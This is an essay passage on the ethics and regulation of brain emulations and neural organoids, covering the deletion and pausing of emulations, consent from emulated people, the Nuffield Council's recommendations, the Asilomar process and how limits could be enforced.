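Humane killing in animal experiments means causing death with as little pain and fear as possible. This is easy with an emulation, because the computer can stop between one step of the calculation and the next. It is harder to decide which kinds of stopping count as killing.

Pausing an emulated brain doesn't seem to kill it. *Killed by bad philosophy* describes surgery in which doctors cool a patient's brain to 10°C. All communication between the neurons stops for about an hour, and the patient then wakes as if from an ordinary anaesthetic. If the patient hasn't died, neither has an emulated mouse that a laboratory stops on Friday and restarts on Monday. A pause that nobody intends to end is harder to distinguish from death, even if the emulation's file still exists.

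Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and it permanently ends the individual's experience and identity. An emulation can lose only part of its experience and identity. If an accident destroys it and its keeper restores the previous day's backup, it loses a day of memories, which Sandberg calls a "partial death" and considers less bad. If a laboratory deletes one of many copies, the loss seems small for the same reason.

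BioEdge questions whether repeatedly deleting copies respects the emulation's dignity. The word "dignity" doesn't settle much. A stronger objection is that a backup preserves the individual only as it was at the time of the backup. A copy that has lived for a year since then has experiences that no backup contains, and deleting it ends that life even if another copy continues.

How much this matters for a mouse depends on whether painless death harms it. Beauchamp and DeGrazia describe freedom from premature death as a controversial basic need. Savulescu argues that death is worse for more self-aware animals because they have expectations and perhaps plans. He suggests that a painless early death for a chicken might be acceptable for especially important research, but that it would be wrong to kill a great ape before it had lived a decent span. On that view, deleting an emulated mouse after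 a short run is a minor harm, and keeping it running alone in an empty virtual box could easily be worse.

The saved files need their own rules. If the team saved a state while the mouse was in pain, the pain would resume every time somebody ran the file. The laboratory should delete such files once nobody needs them to check the results, and keep a state from before the injury if other scientists may want to repeat the study.

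### Consent from a person who becomes software

Human emulation is much further off, but it raises a question of consent because people, unlike mice, can agree to take part. Suppose a woman volunteers for a scan and agrees that her emulation will undergo a painful experiment. The scan will most likely destroy her brain, and Live Science compares this to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The emulation then wakes up and remembers having agreed.

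If the emulation is the same person who gave consent, she may still withdraw, as research participants may at any time. If it is a new person, someone else gave the consent. In either case, the experiment may continue only if the emulation agrees, so the committee doesn't have to decide whether it is the same person before giving it the right to refuse.

Neither answer shows that creating the emulation was acceptable. Chomanski points out that an emulation can't agree beforehand to a life in which others control its hardware and surroundings. He suggests that if the procedure preserves the original person, she could arrange protection for her emulated life before the scan.

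An emulation can't withdraw from a study and go home as a human participant can, and if its only alternative is deletion, its agreement means very little. The laboratory would have to set aside money and computing power so that an emulation that refused could go on living in a tolerable environment. The emulation would also need a way to contact someone outside the laboratory. Gizmodo mentions "time-rate rights", a possible right to run at the speed of the physical world. Without a similar protection, an emulation might be unable to hold a normal conversation with the person it asked for help.

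Saved states create a form of pressure that no human volunteer has faced. If the emulation refuses, the researchers could restore it to the moment before they asked and try a different approach. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, the chance of at least one "yes" in 30 attempts is about 96%. The copy that agrees will not remember that the others refused. A refusal should therefore apply to every copy that the team restarts from the same state, and someone outside the team should hold a record of every run. Researchers also must not edit an emulation to make it more willing.

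Live Science reports that Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation could volunteer for an agonising or lethal experiment, knowing that a backup would replace it. Current research ethics forbids people to do anything comparable to themselves. The backup makes the death less bad, but it doesn't reduce the suffering of the copy in the experiment, which may change its mind halfway through. That copy should at least be able to stop the experiment.

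### Privacy and copying

A scan detailed enough to run as an emulation would contain a person's memories, including what other people had told her in confidence. Sandberg would give emulations strict privacy protection. He would also give emulated people legal protection for, or ownership of, the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Chomanski quotes him as adding that encryption or tamper-resistant hardware might help. But encryption that keeps the laboratory out of an emulated person's mind could also hide abuse from an inspector. The inspector would need a way to speak to the person privately without reading her memories.

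Copying a person's brain scan without permission would be worse than an ordinary data leak, because whoever stole the file could run it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open methods and open-source software for brain emulation, but add that openness may be more dangerous if computers cannot be secured. A laboratory can publish its software without publishing anyone's brain scan, and human scans should not become open data as maps of fly brains have. Nobody should copy the scan or start another run without the emulated person's permission.

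Existing research rules might not cover experiments on an emulated brain. The American Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual. The volunteer would fit that definition until the scan, but afterwards she would probably be dead, and the program would hardly fit it. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) points to another gap, since much simulation of people may not count as research. A clinic might simulate a patient's responses to plan her treatment, and an employer might simulate which of its staff will burn out. The paper recommends review in proportion to the risk, and says that simulated people should supplement real participants rather than replace them. Today's simulations of this kind are nothing like brain emulations, but an employer with a human emulation could also describe its treatment of that emulation as management rather than research.

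### Questions for a committee

The author drew the following questions from the arguments above; they are not an existing standard. A committee could already put all but the last to a team working with a fly connectome model, though most of the answers would be short.

1. Which features of the animal does the simulation reproduce, and does the team assume the same accuracy when it describes the benefits and the harms?
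2. How many live animals will the team use to build or check the simulation, and which animal experiments will it cancel?
3. How many runs will there be, including tests and faulty versions, and how many different animals do they represent?
4. How long will each run last in simulated time, and how strong is the worst stimulus?
5. How likely would sentience have to be for the study to do more expected harm than the same study on live animals?
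6. Could the team answer its question with part of the brain, or with the pain system switched off?
7. What activity will make the program pause automatically, and who decides whether it may resume?
8. Which saved states will the team keep, who can restart them, and when will it delete them?
9. If the emulation is of a person, can every copy refuse to take part and still go on living?

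## Who could set and enforce limits?

A committee can ask researchers questions like these only if they have to submit their plans to it. Most scientists who study neural tissue in a dish don't need approval from a specialised committee, and no law requires anyone to seek approval before running a simulated brain. Several groups want to change this for organoids, mainly by writing guidance. Its effect will depend on who has to follow it and what happens to those who don't.

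### The British plan

The most detailed plan comes from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which published it in May 2026. Its working group regards today's organoids as models of the brain, not brains, and concluded that a law to regulate them would be "premature". It made nine recommendations, none of them binding:

| | What should happen | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work out how future laws could cover new biotechnologies quickly | The government, with its Regulatory Innovation Office |
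| 2 | Write best practice guidance on neural organoids | An alliance of regulators, tissue banks, funders, journal editors and neuroscientists |
| 3 | Refuse tissue to foreign projects that British law or accepted ethical standards would not allow | Tissue banks |
| 4 | Pay for studies of public attitudes, including any "red lines" | Research funders |
| 5 | Log every organoid project, and update the entry if plans change | Universities and companies |
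| 6 | Discuss how to collect these records centrally | Biobanks, research institutions, funders and regulators |
| 7 | Update the 2016 guidance on human material in animals | The Home Office |
| 8 | Review donor consent, and mention neural organoids on the form where that use is realistic | Research institutions and biobanks |
| 9 | Use standard terms and follow the national agreement on research integrity | Scientists and journal editors |

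The second recommendation matters most for the tissue itself. The guidance would define sentience for this purpose and list features of an organoid, or steps in an experiment, that might indicate it. Finding one would lead to closer ethical review rather than automatically halting the experiment. The Council wants the guidance to suit companies too, because more of the research is moving into the private sector, where there may be no ethics committee.

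The project log would fill a basic gap, since even universities don't consistently record what organoid research their staff are doing. But a small company would keep the log for itself. The Council sees a strong case for a national register but points out that nobody has the power to make laboratories contribute to one.

The Council's case against legislation has a weakness. It wants the government to reconsider if organoids begin to show signs of sentience, but without reliable records, laboratories might get close without anyone noticing. A short law that only required registration would solve this without restricting any experiment. It could protect commercial secrets by requiring laboratories to report only which brain regions the tissue models, how long it has been growing and whether it is in a closed loop.

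The Nuffield Council on Bioethics asks the Home Office to take account of organoid transplants and recent changes in how the law treats animal sentience. The current guidance endorses three categories that the Academy of Medical Sciences drew up in 2011. Category 1 projects need only the usual licence, category 2 projects also need scrutiny by an expert body, and category 3 projects lack a compelling scientific justification or raise very strong ethical concerns. Category 2 includes work that might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way, but nobody has defined that phrase. Updated guidance could instead specify changes that matter to the animal, such as greater sensitivity to pain. The Council leaves open whether animals with grafts need extra protection and doesn't propose bringing organoids in a dish under animal law.

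The search for public "red lines" will need care. In a 2021 survey of nearly 5,000 Americans by the sociologist John Evans, 38% believed that an organoid could share the thoughts of the person whose cells it came from, according to The Scientist. Scientists consider this implausible. The belief is a good reason to tell donors about organoids before they consent, but a poor basis for deciding what researchers may do to the tissue. Public discussions in which people first learn about the science would be more useful than another poll.

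The British Neuroscience Association (2026) reported in July that a meeting had agreed to set up the alliance. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026) announced on 29 October that the Council would lead it. The members include the Human Tissue Authority and the Home Office unit that licenses animal experiments. The Home Office unit could use the guidance when it considers a transplant study. The Human Tissue Authority has no power over organoids, so it can only advise on them.

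### The call for international oversight

Sergiu Pașca, Hank Greely and others first called for guidelines on brain organoids in 2018. In 2024 Greely met 16 colleagues to draft recommendations, but they doubted that a group of neuroscientists and bioethicists had the knowledge or legitimacy to write them alone. *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid and assembloid research* (Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) instead calls for a "continuing international process" to watch and guide the field.

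The main argument for a continuing process is that existing bodies see too little of the research or act too rarely. A local committee reviews one project at a time, so it wouldn't notice if fifty laboratories each took a small step in the same direction. The stem cell society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years. Insoo Hyun, who chaired the group responsible for organoids in the 2021 edition, told Hamilton (2025) that his field had taken a wait-and-see attitude and that the time to recommend oversight had come "rather quickly".

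More than 70 people met at Asilomar in November 2025 to discuss what such a process should do. According to the 2025 Asilomar Conference report, published in September 2026, they broadly agreed on five functions:

- watching publications, conferences and funding for new capabilities
- bringing scientists, patients, ethicists and others together regularly
- writing practical guidance
- advising and training local committees
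- listening to the public as well as informing it

Participants also suggested how to recognise an organoid that needs closer review. Scientists could compare its complexity with that of animals whose abilities they know, or look for sustained rhythmic activity, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. But nobody set a threshold for any of these. The Transmitter reported that participants made no decisions at the meeting. They left open whether to create a new organisation, who would choose its members, whom it would answer to and how often it would meet.

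Worldview Studio, the company that ran the meeting, has outlined a process of two to three years as the next step. It would produce draft guidelines on transplants into animals, donor consent, possible military misuse, public communication and medical treatments. The list doesn't include the possible suffering of an organoid in a dish. The report assigns the question of thresholds to a parallel academic discussion and recommends that the guidelines should not normally wait for it. This order makes sense if consent and animal welfare are more urgent, as most participants seemed to think, but the first international guidelines could then appear without any review triggers. The British alliance, whose planned work includes sentience, may propose such triggers first.

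In *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, Collins reports a broad feeling at the meeting that "bright lines" or prohibitions might deprive patients of valuable treatments. That is a reasonable objection to a ban but a much weaker one to a review trigger, which does not stop research by itself and would give local committees the concrete advice that Greely says they need.

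### Guidance in other countries

China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee issued national guidelines on organoid research on 29 April 2025, according to *Charting bioethical frontiers* (Zhou, Lei and Han, 2025). The Nuffield Council, which relied on Zhou, Lei and Han's English commentary, believes the guidelines are the first anywhere to focus on organoid research. The guidelines call for specialised ethics committees and for consent that lets donors decide again when research takes an unexpected direction. They also call for limits on mixing human and animal cells, and for several methods of checking neural organoids for signs of consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity.

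The guidelines don't yet include numerical limits, so researchers could record from their organoids every week and still not know which results should worry them. Regular monitoring would at least give scientists data to choose a threshold later.

The European Union's animal law does not cover organoids. From 2021 to 2024, a research project there called HYBRIDA studied the ethical and legal problems that organoids raise. Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, considers current rules adequate for neural organoids in a dish, though it recommends continued monitoring and a specialised ethics review when researchers transplant them into animals' brains.

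Japan leaves the oversight of animal experiments largely to institutions, which follow ministry guidelines instead of applying for government licences. Japanese ethicists also helped to write *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), which presents the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group's recommendations. Its thirty authors include Koplin, Savulescu, Browning, Niikawa and Sawai, who have proposed quite different limits elsewhere. They describe it as the region's first comprehensive ethical framework for this research, but nobody has to adopt it. The group needs the technical knowledge of Brett Kagan, a joint first author, but his employer, Cortical Labs, has a financial interest in light rules.

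### Who can make researchers comply?

Guidance can have real force if someone with power over researchers adopts it. Many funders require or encourage scientists to follow the stem cell society's guidelines, and journals check that papers comply with them. Asilomar participants hoped funders and journals would do the same with new guidance on organoids.

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Main limitation |
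|---|---|---|
| Funders | Anyone who depends on their grants | Misses companies with private money |
| Journals | Anyone who wants to publish in them | Editors see the work only after the experiment |
| Tissue banks | Public and private laboratories that need their cells | Misses companies with their own cell lines |
| Institutional committees | Staff and students | Many companies have none |
| Legislation | Everyone in the country | Slow to change, and hard to apply to work abroad |

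Funders are in the best position to prevent a harmful experiment, because they can require approval before they release money. A journal can ask authors to certify that a committee reviewed their work, but this achieves little if the rules require no review, as with the Bristol Braille study.

Tissue banks can influence companies that funders can't. The Nuffield Council heard that some banks feel unable to refuse requests from countries with lower standards of animal welfare. The Council's third recommendation would give them a reason to refuse. But a bank has little control once it has sent the cells, because the recipient can keep growing them.

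The 1975 Asilomar meeting led to guidelines on genetic engineering that were binding only on institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health. Two years later, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Even a local law can therefore cover laboratories that funding rules don't.

A determined scientist can evade voluntary limits. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although scientific bodies had advised against such experiments. Chinese investigators reported that he had raised the money himself and forged an ethics review, so neither funders nor committees were able to stop him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the girls were born. Organoid research is far less dangerous to people, so it doesn't need equally strict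 rules, but a company ignoring guidance on organoids would face fewer obstacles than he did.

### Companies, remote users and hobbyists

Suppose a programmer in Leeds rents living neurons on a chip in Melbourne and sends them random pulses for a week. She has no grant, no plan to publish and no ethics committee. The Nuffield Council's advice on sending tissue abroad doesn't cover her experiment, because the cells stay in Melbourne. Koplin and Savulescu found in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* that Australia's rules, like America's, dealt with the source and handling of human tissue, not with the moral status of organoids.

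The company that hosts the neurons is the obvious one to regulate. Every pulse passes through its equipment, so it can limit how strong the pulses are, record each session and refuse certain experiments. By licensing a few hosts, a government could restrict what thousands of users do without finding each of them. Licensing hosts would work less well for customers who buy a device and keep it at home, but the seller could build some of the same limits into it.

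The British alliance plans to consider organoids that researchers combine with "computational technologies", which should include this kind of biocomputer. Its announcement doesn't mention software that runs without living tissue. The Asilomar process, the Chinese guidelines and the Asia Pacific recommendations all concern organoids or related tissue, so none of them covers a brain emulation. The European Union's AI Act protects people from AI systems but doesn't protect the systems themselves, and it exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research.

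Of the measures in the table, only legislation could reach hobbyists who run fly models at home. A law against simulating a fly on a laptop would be very intrusive and, as far as anyone can tell, would protect nothing. Someone could reasonably leave fly models unregulated and still want rules for an accurate emulation of a mouse.

An emulated mouse would be easier to control at the laboratory that mapped its brain than after copies of the file had spread. The laboratory would probably need a large grant and, in Europe, permission to experiment on the animals. A funder could require the laboratory to share the file only with users who accepted independent review, but if one user leaked it, nobody could recall the copies. Controlling access to computers might also help at first, because few organisations own machines powerful enough to simulate a mouse's brain in detail, but this would become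 less effective as computers became cheaper.

### The precedent of the octopus

A government that wanted binding limits could extend its animal law to new subjects. Birch and Browning proposed this for some organoids, and lawmakers have already done it for some invertebrates. Britain added the common octopus to its 1986 Act in 1993. In 2005 a scientific panel of the European Food Safety Authority concluded that cephalopods and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters, could experience pain and distress, and recommended protecting both groups. The European Commission's 2008 proposal included both, but the final Directive of 2010 covered only cephalopods. The new rules took effect in 2013, when Britain also extended its Act to all cephalopods.

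The precedent shows that a legislature can protect a new group without waiting for certainty about what it feels. It also shows that the process is slow, since eight years passed between the panel's advice and the new rules. The same panel recommended protecting crabs, but the Directive still doesn't cover them, so protection depended on politics as well as evidence.

Cephalopods were also an easier case than organoids. The evidence for protecting them came partly from their behaviour, and inspectors can recognise the animals. Scientists still had to work out how to apply the rules, and in 2015 they published detailed guidelines on housing, anaesthetising and humanely killing cephalopods. For organoids, they would first have to decide what counts as a sign of distress.

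The strongest reason to use animal law is that it already has licences, inspectors and criminal penalties. In Britain it applies equally to private companies and universities. Using it would also bring in the 3Rs and harm–benefit analysis. But British ministers' existing power lets them add only invertebrates, so Parliament would have to pass a new Act to cover human tissue. The benefits would be smaller in the United States, because federal animal rules leave out much private research.

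### A separate review body

The alternative is a specialist body for neural tissue, and perhaps for emulations. Britain did something similar for human embryos. In 1985, a year after Mary Warnock's committee proposed a regulator, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority. It issued licences until 1991, when a regulator with legal powers took over. Scientists had workable rules in the meantime, and Parliament could see how they operated before making them compulsory. The new alliance could develop in the same way, although so far it plans only to write guidance.

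A specialist body could bring together experts in stem cells, consciousness and computing. It could consider a donor's wishes and the tissue's possible welfare in the same review, which an animal committee isn't set up to do. If new evidence made brainstem tissue seem more worrying, it could change its review triggers within months.

The cost of a new organisation might be hard to justify, because few current projects would need its oversight. Researchers who transplanted organoids into rats could need approval from two bodies that disagreed. Asilomar participants also worried that a new organisation would lack credibility and struggle to raise money before it had proved useful. Without legal powers, it would have to rely on funders and journals, so it would miss the same companies they do.

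For neural tissue, the best approach seems to be for Parliament to give ministers the power to bring specified kinds under the 1986 Act, with a specialist committee advising them when to use it. No laboratory would need a new licence until ministers used the power, which largely answers the Nuffield Council's concern that legislation now would be disproportionate. But the power would let ministers create new crimes with little debate, so Parliament should require a public explanation from the committee and a vote on each extension.

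Emulations fit animal law less easily. An inspector can visit a laboratory and look at its mice, but to check on an emulation she would need records of every run and access to the saved states, possibly on a server in another country. A specialist body would be better at this, but it would need the legal power to demand the records. It would also need agreements with regulators abroad, because otherwise a company could avoid review by renting a computer in another country.
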